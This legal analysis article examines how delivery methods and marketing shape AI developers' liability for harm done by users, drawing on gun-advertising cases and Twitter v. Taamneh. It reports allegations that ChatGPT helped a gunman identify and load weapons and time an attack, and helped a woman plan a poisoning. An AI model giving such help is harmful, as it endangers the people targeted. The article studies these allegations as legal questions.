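# How marketing and service delivery affect AI developers' liability for harm done by users

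## Secondary liability and the ways an AI model is delivered

When a person uses an AI model to injure or defraud somebody, the victim can sue that person and can also try to sue the model's developer. Whether the suit against the developer succeeds depends mostly on tort law, the branch of private law under which injured people claim compensation. In the United States, judges have made most of that law, and it differs from state to state. How the developer delivers the model and how it promotes it are recurring issues. The method of delivery determines what the developer could see and stop once people were using the model. Advertising shapes what users reasonably expect, and it can amount to encouraging a wrong.

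A suit over a shooting at Florida State University raises most of these difficulties. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at the university's student union. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, sued a group of OpenAI companies and the accused gunman, a student named Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in May 2026. Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that Ikner uploaded photographs of his guns to OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which identified them and explained how to use them, and that after parking beside the building he asked it about loading a shotgun. She also alleges that he asked it when the union was busiest, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Ikner has pleaded not guilty to murder. Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesman for OpenAI denied wrongdoing.

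### Direct and secondary liability

A developer faces direct liability for its own wrong, such as releasing a defective product or acting carelessly, and secondary liability for helping someone else commit a wrong. The counts in Joshi's complaint include defective design, negligent design and failure to warn, which all allege faults of OpenAI's own, and battery, which is brought against Ikner alone. Another count, negligent entrustment, is also a direct claim, although it resembles secondary liability in that no harm occurs until the user acts. The alleged wrong is OpenAI's own decision to leave ChatGPT in the hands of someone it should have known was dangerous.

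Plaintiffs often plead both negligence and aiding and abetting because the two claims have different requirements. Only negligence requires that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards that person), and only aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong. A plaintiff who loses on one of these points may therefore still have a case. In *Marion v. Bryn Mawr Trust Company*, a court-appointed receiver sued a Pennsylvania bank for negligence and for aiding a Ponzi scheme in certificates of deposit, which Robert Bentley had run through accounts at the bank. The trial judge threw out the aiding claim, and a jury then found the bank not negligent. Writing for the state's supreme court, Justice Dougherty (2023) held that Pennsylvania law does recognise the aiding claim, and the case went back for a new trial. Plaintiffs also have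 a financial reason to sue someone other than the main wrongdoer. As Dougherty observed, the main fraudster often cannot compensate his victims in full, and the same is true of most people who commit violent crimes.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

American courts usually take the elements of aiding and abetting from section 876(b) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatements are summaries of judge-made law written by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and professors. Courts may follow them but don't have to. Under section 876(b), a person is liable for harm from another's wrong if he knows that the other's conduct is a breach of duty and gives "substantial assistance or encouragement" to it. Under California's model jury instruction, reproduced in FormsWorkflow's *3610. Aiding and Abetting Tort Essential Factual Elements* (2008), the help must also have been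 a substantial factor in causing the harm, and knowing about the wrong and failing to prevent it is not enough.

Most of the dispute is over knowledge. In the Bryn Mawr case, the intermediate court had thought "intentional ignorance" sufficient, so a bank could be liable if it should have known and deliberately avoided finding out. Dougherty rejected that standard and required actual knowledge, citing decisions from many other states. This matters a good deal for AI suits. Joshi pleads that OpenAI "knew or should have known" that Ikner was likely to use ChatGPT dangerously. Under the Pennsylvania rule, showing that OpenAI "should have known" can support a claim of negligence but not one of aiding and abetting. It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. If an employee reads a flagged conversation, the company plainly has some knowledge of it. Whether the company knows something merely because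 its servers processed the words is a harder question that the bank cases do not resolve.

Some courts require more than knowledge. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) the US Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", as Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts, and criminal law generally requires a purpose that the crime succeed. The less familiar section 876(c) does not contain the word "knows". It covers a person who gives substantial assistance towards a wrongful result when his own conduct, taken separately, breaches a duty to the victim. For a developer, this standard is close to negligence.

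Negligence has four elements: a duty of care, a breach of it, a sufficient causal link, and an injury of a kind the law compensates. According to the AI policy group Fathom, judging breach means asking how likely and severe the harm was and how burdensome the missing precautions would have been. The duty is broad where the defendant's own activity creates the risk (misfeasance) and much narrower where the defendant only failed to protect someone from a third person (nonfeasance). The plaintiff therefore describes OpenAI as having released a system that coached a gunman, while a defence lawyer would say the company only failed to stop him.

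A user's deliberate crime also makes it harder to show that the developer was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for liability. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says the modern trend is that misuse by a third party breaks the causal link only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Developers are badly placed to argue that, because they have publicly warned that people may misuse their models. But the paper adds that foreseeability is a pliable idea, and that some courts have, on policy grounds, shielded gun makers from liability even for misuse that anyone could foresee. It predicts that states will diverge over AI as they have over guns.

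Strict products liability depends on the condition of the product, and the plaintiff need not prove a duty or its breach. *Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2025) explains that the seller of a defective product is liable for the physical harm it causes, and that a product may be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. The defect must normally have existed when the product left the seller's control. Joshi invokes two tests for design defects. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if the dangers of its design outweigh its benefits. Marketing affects what consumers expect, and Joshi alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as helpful, neutral and safe. She also lists alternative designs that she considers feasible, including real-time detection of risk signals and referral of dangerous conversations to a human reviewer.

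The label "strict" is somewhat too strong for products liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules that varies by state, and a test that weighs risks against benefits is close to asking whether the designer was reasonable. The plaintiff's main advantage is that she does not have to show what the company knew.

### Goods and services

This helps a plaintiff only if the model is a product. Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other items, such as electricity, qualify when the context of their distribution and use is "sufficiently analogous" to that of tangible personal property. Services do not qualify, even when a business sells them.

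The reasons go back to mass production. In the nineteenth century an injured buyer could sue a manufacturer only if the two had a contract, which made sense when people bought from local craftsmen. Once factories sold through distributors, almost no buyer had such a contract, and courts dropped the requirement, most famously in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). Strict liability went further because, as Sanchez explains, a consumer can rarely find out how a manufacturer was careless, while the manufacturer knows its designs and can spread the cost of accidents. A service was traditionally a piece of work that one person did for another, and a court could compare it with what a careful provider would have done. A provider who took care was not liable for a bad result. A chatbot is hard to classify because it produces a new answer for each user, like a service, but uses one design for millions of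 users, like a mass-produced product.

Lawyers disagree about whether section 19 limits products to physical things. Bexis (2023), on the Drug and Device Law blog, reads it that way. Sanchez reads it as having opened the category to intangibles, and the electricity cases support her, since most courts hold that electricity becomes a product once it passes through the customer's meter. Where a sale mixes goods and services, a plaintiff in California must show that the buyer mainly wanted the product. Courts have split on apps. In 2020 a California state court held that people download the Uber app to get a ride, which is a service. In 2024 a federal court in the same state held that the app was a product. The American Law Institute noted that the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, applying section 19 to a New Jersey claim, held that the software before it was not a product.

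Product liability law has a separate exclusion for expression. Courts have refused to treat the ideas in books, films and video games as products, even when the cassette or cartridge carrying them was clearly a product. AI companies now rely on this exclusion. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him* (2026), they argue in pending cases that chatbot output is protected speech outside product liability law. Plaintiffs can respond that they are challenging the design that produced the words, and a federal court in Florida accepted a version of this argument for a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

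### Four forms of delivery

Because section 19 takes into account the context of distribution and use, the way a model reaches the user matters. Developers deliver models in four main ways. A consumer chatbot is an app or website that the developer runs. A programming interface lets another business send requests to the model from its own software. An agent carries out tasks through the user's accounts, for example by sending email or making purchases. In these three cases the model is usually hosted, meaning it runs on servers the developer controls. The fourth way is to release an open-weight model, which users run themselves after downloading its weights, the numbers that training produced.

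| Form of delivery | What the developer can see after release | What it can change | What it can refuse | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Conversations and account history, subject to privacy and storage rules | The model, its instructions and its filters, for every user | Any single request | An account, a feature or the whole model |
| Programming interface | Requests and answers, unless the contract limits storage; often not the end user's identity | The model, but not the customer's own software | Any single request | The customer's access, and with it that of all the customer's users |
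| Agent using the user's accounts | Instructions, plus the material and actions that pass through its servers | The model, the agent's permissions and the points where it must ask for approval | A task or a single step | A running task, but not a message already sent or a payment already made |
| Downloadable weights | Almost nothing, unless users report it | Later versions, not copies already downloaded | Nothing itself; users can train away the model's built-in refusals | Only its own distribution of the files |

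The consumer chatbot gives a plaintiff the most facts to support a claim of secondary liability. Joshi alleges that OpenAI could suspend, restrict or terminate accounts and impose safeguards on individual users. OpenAI's response to another case supports this. After a North Carolina man sued in November 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to poison him, the company said that it had banned the user and given information to the police, Daily Pioneer reported. (Prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for insufficient evidence.) However, neither the power to ban a user nor a later ban shows what the company knew beforehand.

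When a developer offers its model through a programming interface, the business that built the app may know who the user is and why they are asking, while the developer receives what may look like ordinary requests for marketing copy. Agents raise a different problem because the developer's system performs part of the wrong when it sends a fraudulent email, whereas a chatbot would only have drafted it.

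When a developer releases downloadable weights, its liability depends almost entirely on choices it made before release. A developer that cannot see its users will seldom have actual knowledge of a particular crime, so aiding and abetting is hard to prove, but a negligence claim is still possible. Van der Merwe and colleagues think liability is plausible if, for example, a company releases a powerful system without evaluating its potential for misuse or fitting reasonable safeguards, and a criminal then uses it to write a destructive computer worm.

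### Product, service or active participant

A court can therefore treat the same model in three ways. If the model is a product, the plaintiff must prove that it was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If it is a service, she must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it. If the developer was an active participant, meaning a supplier whose own acts form part of the wrong, she must prove what it did and, if she claims that it aided the wrong, that it knew what wrong it was aiding. These categories can overlap, since a seller of products can also be negligent and a service provider can be an accomplice.

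A hosted model looks like a service because the developer never hands it over, but that continuing control also makes it easier to show that the developer could have known about the harm and acted. Weights look more like goods, though they are intangible and developers often give them away, which fits poorly with the words "distributed commercially". In her pleading, Joshi makes two claims that are in tension, alleging both that ChatGPT was defective when it "left the hands" of OpenAI and that OpenAI "retains control" of it.

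On participation, Just Security compares two American prosecutions. Staff at the classified-advertising site Backpage edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators, and several of its officers pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. FedEx carried parcels for allegedly illegal online pharmacies on the same terms as for its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the charges four days into the trial. These were criminal cases, with a higher bar for intent, but the contrast is useful for tort law too, because a chatbot can give help as detailed and specific as Backpage's while the company offers the same tool to every customer, as FedEx did.

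### What a motion to dismiss decides

Many of the AI rulings so far decide a motion to dismiss, which is a defendant's request to end the suit at the start. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then give her a remedy. The judge need not accept her legal labels, such as calling ChatGPT a product. If the judge denies the motion, the parties exchange evidence, and the developer may still win before or at trial. No judge or jury has yet found that the conversations took place as alleged, that the safeguards were unreasonable, or that better ones would have prevented the harm.

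Such a ruling can decide points of law. According to Sanchez, the judge, not the jury, decides whether something is a product, and a plaintiff can lose on that question immediately. This happened in 2022, when a federal court in California dismissed a suit that blamed a Netflix series for a girl's suicide. But a judge who rules at this stage is relying on the plaintiff's description of the software, and may view the software differently after seeing evidence. One trial court's ruling also does not bind another, which is how one court could treat Uber's app as a service and another could treat it as a product. Final decisions come slowly, and most viable tort claims settle before judgment. The receiver in the Bryn Mawr case sued in 2004 and lost before a jury in 2018, and in 2023 the state's highest court sent the case back for another trial.

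## Soto v. Bushmaster: liability for how guns were advertised

Gun makers faced claims about their advertising decades before AI developers did. A gun that fires when someone pulls the trigger is working as designed, so someone shot by a criminal can seldom argue that the gun was defective. In the 1990s, victims' lawyers began to argue instead that gun makers had been careless in how they sold and promoted guns.

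### Negligent marketing before 2005

The case that went furthest began in federal court in New York, where relatives of people killed in handgun shootings sued dozens of makers. They argued that the makers shipped more guns to states with weak gun laws than lawful buyers there wanted, and that traffickers carried the surplus north. A jury found three makers liable to one survivor, Steven Fox, and his mother. Nobody had recovered the gun that wounded Fox, so the trial judge let the jury divide liability according to each maker's share of the market. On appeal, the federal judges asked the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, whether the makers owed the plaintiffs a duty of care in marketing and distributing handguns, and whether a court could apportion liability by market share. It answered no to both in *Hamilton v Beretta U.S.A. Corp* (2001).

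The court held that foreseeing a harm does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. A defendant must control other people's conduct only if its relationship with the wrongdoer gives it actual control, or its relationship with the victim requires it to protect them. The gun makers had neither kind of relationship. A gun typically passed from the maker to a licensed distributor, then to a dealer and at least one buyer, and often to a thief or trafficker, before it reached the person who fired it. The judges also worried about the enormous number of possible plaintiffs. They left room for a narrower claim against a maker that knew, or had reason to know, that a particular distributor regularly supplied traffickers.

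Market-share liability came from litigation over DES, a drug that many companies had sold in identical form. It failed in gun litigation because guns are not identical and their makers had not all sold them in the same way, so a company's market share was a poor measure of the risk it had created.

*Hamilton* was mainly about distribution, whereas the California case was about how a manufacturer promoted a particular gun. In July 1993 Gian Luigi Ferri killed eight people at an office building in San Francisco, mostly with two TEC-DC9 pistols made by Navegar. The victims' families pointed out that Navegar's promotional material praised the gun's resistance to fingerprints, a feature that would appeal to criminals. They argued that Navegar had a duty not to add to the risk that guns already pose. An intermediate court agreed, but five justices of the state's supreme court disagreed in *Merrill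 v. Navegar, Inc*, in an opinion by Justice Chin (2001).

Chin rejected the negligence claim under a California statute that barred courts from finding a gun defective in design on the ground that its dangers outweighed its benefits. The families had not pleaded a design defect, but Chin reasoned that calling Navegar careless for selling this gun to the public amounted to saying that the gun's dangers outweighed its benefits, so the statute still applied. The advertising claim failed on causation, because the families had no evidence that Ferri had ever seen the advertisements. The court was ruling on summary judgment, after the parties had exchanged evidence, so the families could no longer argue that such evidence might turn up. California's legislature repealed the statute the following year, but the repeal did not remove the need to prove causation, which has been a difficulty in gun-advertising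 suits ever since.

### The federal shield and its exception

In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), which bars most civil suits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition when the harm comes from someone else's criminal misuse. One of its several exceptions covers defects in design or manufacture, but not when someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act. That rules out a design claim over almost any mass shooting.

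Victims have relied more on the predicate exception. It lets a suit proceed if the maker or seller knowingly broke a state or federal statute (the predicate) "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, and if that breach proximately caused the victim's injury. Everytown Law's *Predicate Exception*, a guide by a gun-control group's lawyers, points out that the exception does not itself create a right to sue, which must still come from state law.

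Much of the litigation has been over the word "applicable". On a narrow reading, it covers only statutes about guns, such as the rules on dealers' records. On a broad reading, it also covers general statutes that apply to gun companies. Every state has a consumer-protection statute that forbids unfair or deceptive marketing, so the broad reading would let plaintiffs bring claims about advertising. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, favours the narrow reading. Its Supreme Court brief (NSSF, 2026) cited *Ileto v. Glock*, in which a federal appeals court refused to let plaintiffs use California's general tort statutes as predicates.

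### The Sandy Hook suit

On 14 December 2012 Adam Lanza, aged twenty, forced his way into Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut, and killed twenty first-grade children and six members of staff in 264 seconds. He used a Bushmaster semiautomatic rifle of the AR-15 type that his mother had bought. The estates of nine victims sued the companies that had made, distributed and sold the rifle. A trial judge struck out their complaint, and they appealed to the Connecticut Supreme Court. To decide whether the complaint should have been struck out, Justice Palmer (2019), in *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC*, had to assume that their allegations were true.

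The families cited Bushmaster's catalogue, which showed soldiers on patrol with its rifles, and an advertisement that read, "Forces of opposition, bow down. You are single-handedly outnumbered." Other material called the rifle the "ultimate combat weapons system". The families accepted that a civilian may lawfully own such a rifle for hunting, target shooting or defending a home. But they argued that the advertisements promoted going on the offensive with it, which no civilian may lawfully do, and that this was an unfair trade practice under the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA).

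None of the advertisements told anybody to commit a crime, and a reader could take the soldiers and slogans as bravado. A jury would have to decide whether the advertisements promoted illegal attacks. Palmer decided only that the state's statute prohibited them if they did. He saw no free-speech obstacle, because the First Amendment does not protect advertising for illegal conduct.

Most of the families' other theories failed. They had pleaded negligent entrustment, the claim that Joshi now makes about ChatGPT, arguing that civilians as a class were bound to misuse such a rifle. Palmer held that a supplier must have reason to expect misuse by the particular person it supplies, and the families had not alleged this about the distributor, the shop or Lanza's mother. The developer of a hosted chatbot deals with its users directly, so this obstacle may not arise. The families also argued that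 selling the rifle to civilians at all was an unfair practice. That claim came too late, because Lanza's mother had bought the rifle in 2010 and CUTPA gives plaintiffs three years to sue. The advertising claim survived because their complaint could be read as alleging that the campaign had continued up to the shooting.

The companies also argued that only customers, competitors and others in a business relationship with them could sue under CUTPA. Palmer disagreed, so a victim need not have bought the product to sue under it. He also rejected their argument that Connecticut's products liability statute displaced the advertising claim.

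Palmer then turned to PLCAA and adopted the broad reading of "applicable". He reasoned that Congress could have required the predicate statute to be specific to guns but had not. Congress had also included the word "marketing" when no federal statute dealt specifically with gun advertising, so the narrow reading would give that word little effect. The states had long regulated advertising that endangers public safety, and he did not think Congress would remove that power without saying so clearly.

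The court split 4 to 3, according to the law firm Day Pitney's *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), and the justices disagreed about federal law. In his dissent at the Connecticut Supreme Court (2019), Chief Justice Robinson concluded that the exception covers only statutes that specifically govern the sale and marketing of firearms. CUTPA governs a broad range of commerce, so he would have affirmed the order striking the whole complaint. His concern is understandable, because Congress passed PLCAA to stop suits like *Hamilton*, and a plaintiff might get around it by relabeling negligent marketing as an unfair trade practice. The majority answered that the exception still requires a knowing violation and proof of cause, neither of which a general complaint about overselling would satisfy.

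The US Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in 2019. Remington, which owned the Bushmaster brand, then went bankrupt, and in February 2022 its insurers agreed to pay the families $73 million. The case settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the advertisements promoted illegal attacks or influenced Lanza.

### From the advertisement to the crime

The families in *Soto* alleged that Lanza admired the military and had hoped to join the Army Rangers, and that on the morning of the attack he chose the Bushmaster over other guns in the house partly because its marketing associated it with soldiers. With a less lethal weapon, they said, he would have killed fewer people. On this theory, which was more modest than press coverage tended to suggest, an advertisement can be a cause of some of the deaths even if the killer had already decided to kill. Palmer let the claim go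 forward but warned that proving it might be "a Herculean task".

A later case contains the fullest judicial argument about this step. On 22 April 2022, a 23-year-old man fired about 239 rounds from an apartment overlooking the Edmund Burke School in Washington, D.C., and then killed himself. Karen Lowy, who was waiting in her car for her daughter, and Antonio Harris, a security guard, survived with severe injuries. They sued more than a dozen makers of rifles, accessories and ammunition, mainly under Virginia's false-advertising and consumer-protection statutes.

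In 2024 a federal trial judge dismissed the suits for lack of standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. Standing requires an injury "fairly traceable" to the defendant's conduct. The judge held that when a third person inflicts the injury, the defendant's conduct must have had a "determinative or coercive effect" on that person. He found that the plaintiffs had no facts to show that the shooter relied on the advertising when he bought the products. Even if it had persuaded him to buy them, the plaintiffs had not alleged that it drove him to attack a school.

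A federal appeals court reversed that ruling by two votes to one. In *Lowy v. Daniel Defense, LLC*, Judge King (2026) held that it was enough if the advertising had a "predictable effect" on the shooter, and that the plaintiffs had also met the stricter test. He relied on their allegations that the makers aimed their advertising at impulsive young men, knowing that such men commit mass shootings, and that some of the images closely resembled the sniper attack that followed. The shooter had called himself "an AR-15 aficionado" on Wikipedia. According to the plaintiffs, he owned many other weapons and accessories but chose the defendants' products for the attack.

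The plaintiffs' case was weakest on what the shooter had seen. They alleged "upon information and belief", a phrase used for facts that a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove, that he was "exposed to and influenced by" the marketing. They did not identify any advertisement that he had looked at. King ruled that they did not have to, because the evidence about his contact with the marketing was held by the makers, who run the websites, social media accounts and mailing lists, and by others such as the police. The gun-control group Giffords (2024) added in a brief supporting the plaintiffs that freedom-of-information laws let the police withhold key facts from victims, and that how much a victim can find out varies greatly from case to case.

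Judge Quattlebaum dissented. He noted that the plaintiffs had filled 35 pages with pictures of online advertisements without alleging that the shooter saw any of them or explaining how an advertisement would lead him to shoot at a school. In his view, they could have looked for evidence by hiring investigators, or by suing the shooter's estate and demanding documents from the makers in that suit. Lowy had made a freedom-of-information request to the FBI, but it was mostly about the weapons and did not specifically ask about the shooter's online activity. Quattlebaum also objected that the plaintiffs said the marketing had influenced the shooter while he was "researching and planning" the attack, when he had presumably already decided to carry it out.

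The objection about timing is strong against a claim that advertising inspired the attack, but much weaker against the argument from *Soto*. Advertising can still persuade a man who is already planning a shooting to choose a deadlier weapon, and Lowy alleged that the marketing made the attack more violent. But if the shooter would otherwise have bought a similar rifle from a competitor, one company's advertising made no difference to the number of people he hit. A plaintiff would need to show that the advertising led him to choose a more dangerous weapon than he otherwise would have, or that it prompted an attack he would not otherwise have made.

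The makers asked the US Supreme Court to intervene. In their petition, quoted on a gun-rights site in *SCOTUS Signals Interest in Case Holding Gunmaker Financially Responsible for Shooting* (Edwards, 2026), they stressed that the plaintiffs did not allege that any maker knew of the shooter or his plans, that he had obtained any product illegally, or that he had used every product he owned in the attack. They argued that each company's only link to the crime was that he owned something it had made. *Supreme Court Punts on Gun Industry's Latest Legal Fight* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the court declined to halt the suits on 7 December 2026. Its refusal to hear the case does not endorse the lower court's decision. The court turned away 15 cases that morning, and according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 12/7/2026* (2026), no justice issued a statement about any of them.

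King's ruling also settles less than the makers' alarm suggests. Standing is easier to show than proximate cause, which the plaintiffs must still prove under both Virginia law and the predicate exception. The trial judge had ruled in the alternative that PLCAA barred the claims. King set that ruling aside without saying whether it was right, because a court that finds it lacks jurisdiction should not decide the merits. Quattlebaum would have dismissed the claims for lack of proximate cause even if the plaintiffs had standing.

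### Later marketing claims

Other recent rulings have mostly let claims about marketing continue. In April 2025 an Illinois trial judge refused to dismiss claims by victims of the 2022 parade shooting in Highland Park, who say that Smith & Wesson aimed its rifle advertising at reckless young men. Daniel Defense, the lead defendant in Lowy's case, faces a similar suit from families in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman attacked a primary school with one of the company's rifles in 2022.

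A New York appeals court has followed *Soto* in a case where the causal step is easier to see. A company called MEAN sold a lock that fixed a magazine to a rifle, and advertised it as a way to comply with the state's gun laws. The man who murdered ten people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 had removed one from his rifle. According to a commentary on CaseMine, the court accepted New York's general statutes on deceptive practices and false advertising as predicates and treated *Soto* as strongly persuasive. Plaintiffs in such a case can argue that a false statement about the lock helped put a rifle on sale that could easily be made illegal, without having to argue about how pictures of soldiers in a catalogue affect a young man.

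State legislatures can also avoid the dispute over general statutes by passing one specifically about guns. New York's law requires the industry to use reasonable safeguards against trafficking, theft and purchases on behalf of someone else, and it allows civil suits over violations. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's challenge to it in June 2026 (Stempel, 2026). Such a statute could serve as a predicate even on Robinson's narrow reading. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a general consumer-protection statute can do so, and its 2025 ruling against Mexico in a suit against American gun makers was about aiding and abetting.

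### Promotion as a separate wrong

Under *Soto*, victims of an illegal use of a product can hold a company liable for promoting that use, even if the product is lawful and works as designed. They need evidence that the promotion contributed to the harm and a law that forbids such promotion, which in these cases has usually been a consumer-protection statute.

The rule does not cover advertising that merely praises what a product can do. Quattlebaum gave the example of a carmaker that boasts about a car's acceleration and a buyer who drives the car into a crowd. He thought the carmaker obviously would not be liable, and nothing in *Soto* suggests otherwise, since drivers may lawfully accelerate quickly. The result might be different if the carmaker had advertised the car as good for ramming people. By the same reasoning, a developer promotes a lawful use if it advertises that its model writes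 fluent emails, but promotes fraud if it advertises the model for writing emails that pass as a bank's.

Few large AI developers are likely to advertise in that way. Joshi alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, which is nearly the opposite of the Sandy Hook families' complaint. Her allegation of deception is closer to the claim about the magazine lock and to the consumer-protection suits that several states have brought against OpenAI. PLCAA does not apply to AI companies, so a plaintiff suing one does not need a predicate statute to overcome it. The plaintiff still has to connect the marketing to the crime, and chat logs may record what help the user received but not whether he ever saw an advertisement for the chatbot.

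## Twitter v. Taamneh: a service open to everyone

A developer accused of helping a criminal will often argue that it offers the same service to everyone. The US Supreme Court accepted that defense from social media companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a suit over a terrorist attack. Few AI suits involve terrorism, but the Court based its reasoning on ordinary tort law, so developers have good reason to cite the decision against any claim of aiding and abetting.

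### The claim against the platforms

In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. American relatives of Nawras Alassaf, who died there, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, the owner of YouTube, under the Anti-Terrorism Act. This federal statute lets Americans injured by international terrorism recover three times their losses. The original act did not mention people who help terrorists, and courts disagreed about whether victims could sue such people. In 2016 Congress passed the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act (JASTA), which let victims sue anyone who aids and abets an act of terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance".

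The family alleged that ISIS had for years used the platforms to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, and that recommendation algorithms had shown its material to the users most likely to be interested. They said the companies knew this in general, earned advertising revenue from the material and removed too little of it. They did not claim that the companies knew an attack on the nightclub was coming.

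A federal appeals court in California let the claim proceed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed on 18 May 2023 in an opinion by Justice Thomas, summarised in Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The case was at the motion-to-dismiss stage, and the justices held that the family's allegations did not amount to aiding and abetting.

On the same day, the Court disposed of a companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, brought by relatives of an American student whom ISIS gunmen had killed in Paris in 2015. Lawyers had expected that case to settle whether Section 230, the statute that protects online services from being treated as publishers of other people's content, covers recommendations. Parr (2024) explains in *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies to Social Media Companies* that the Court never reached that question, and that the Gonzalez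 family had conceded that their allegations of secondary liability were materially identical to those in *Taamneh*.

### A burglar's bookkeeper

JASTA does not define aiding and abetting. Congress instead told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Bernard Welch, a professional burglar, shot Michael Halberstam during a break-in at Halberstam's home. Halberstam's widow sued Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch.

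Welch went out most evenings for about four hours and came back with goods to sell. Hamilton kept the accounts, deposited buyers' cheques in her own name and falsified tax records. The couple became rich with no other visible income. Hamilton was not at the Halberstams' house and did not know that Welch was going to rob it or kill anyone. The court still held her liable for the death. It inferred that she knew she was helping with some kind of property crime at night, and violence is a foreseeable risk of such crime.

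The court found three elements in the older cases. The person the defendant helped must have committed a wrong that caused injury, the defendant must have been generally aware of having a role in illegal activity, and the defendant must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. To decide whether help was substantial, the court weighed six factors: the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, her relationship with the wrongdoer, her state of mind, and how long she had helped.

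Hamilton, the live-in bookkeeper in *Halberstam*, is a poor model for a company with a billion users. Thomas treated the elements and factors as a guide to whether the defendant's participation in the wrong was conscious, voluntary and culpable. He worried that ordinary merchants would otherwise be liable for any misuse of what they sold. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* describes the Court as having "shaken off the directions that Congress tried to give". The criticism has some merit, since Congress had written that it wanted victims to have "the broadest possible basis" for suing. But Congress had also adopted *Halberstam* as a framework, and Hamilton was much more involved in Welch's business than Twitter was in the attack.

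### How knowledge and assistance trade off

Under *Taamneh*, knowledge and assistance work on a sliding scale. A defendant that gave slight help is liable only if there is strong evidence that it knew of the wrong and meant to take part. If the help was direct and extraordinary, a court can infer conscious participation from weaker evidence of the defendant's state of mind.

The link between the help and the particular wrong, which lawyers call the nexus, works in a similar way. The D.C. Circuit, which decided *Halberstam*, gives the fullest account in *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited* (2026). If ISIS had planned the nightclub attack on Facebook, the nexus would have been close, and the family could have succeeded with less evidence of culpability. A more distant link requires proof of intentional help that substantially furthered the wrong. Without a concrete link, plaintiffs must show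 help so pervasive that the defendant was nearly a partner in everything the group did.

Liability requires knowledge wherever a case falls on the scale. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, a defendant must at least have known that its help would be used for further acts of terrorism or would make them materially more likely. Knowing that the recipient is a terrorist group is not enough. But the defendant does not need to have known the details of each attack, just as Hamilton was liable without knowing which house Welch would break into.

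### Why the claim failed

Thomas relied most heavily on the companies' equal treatment of their users. ISIS could open accounts and post videos "just like everyone else". The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test*, a law professor's commentary with long extracts from the opinion, treats that phrase as the core of the ruling. Thomas described the companies' relationship with ISIS as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", the same as with their billion-plus other users. He observed that criminals also use mobile phones and email, and that people don't normally say a phone company aids a drug deal because its conference-call feature made the sale easier.

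The family argued that recommending ISIS videos went beyond passive help. Thomas replied that the algorithms were part of the platforms' infrastructure and appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content", since they matched any material with the users likely to view it. Judge Katzmann took a stricter view of recommendation in a 2019 case about Section 230, which Parr discusses. He imagined an acquaintance who reads everything you have written, decides you would get along with another author and keeps calling with more names. Katzmann thought Facebook's algorithms played a similarly active part in bringing terrorists together. Thomas's answer depends on the platforms not having favoured ISIS, so it would not help a platform that deliberately promoted a terrorist group.

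Once the Court had treated recommendation as infrastructure, the family's remaining complaint was that the companies had failed to remove ISIS. Tort law rarely treats a failure to act as aiding and abetting. The family's argument would have been stronger if the companies had owed an independent duty to remove the material, but the family identified no duty that required communication services to cut off customers who used them for crime. Thomas added that even a breach of such a duty would not have turned "distant inaction" into knowing and substantial assistance.

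The link between the platforms and the attack was also weak. The family did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack, or even that the gunman had ever used Facebook, YouTube or Twitter. Their theory would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack anywhere in the world. A separate allegation, that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS, came closer to ordinary material support, but it failed because the family did not allege how much money was involved.

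### When a routine service becomes participation

The Court said a supplier might be liable if it provided a routine service "in an unusual way", or sold goods so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group would aid a foreseeable attack. Thomas cited a case about a distributor that mailed a doctor far more morphine than any normal practice could use. A platform might also be liable if it consciously selected one group's content for promotion. For this, he cited a New Jersey case about newspaper job advertisements that discriminated by sex. The newspaper had itself created the separate "male" and "female" columns, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes.

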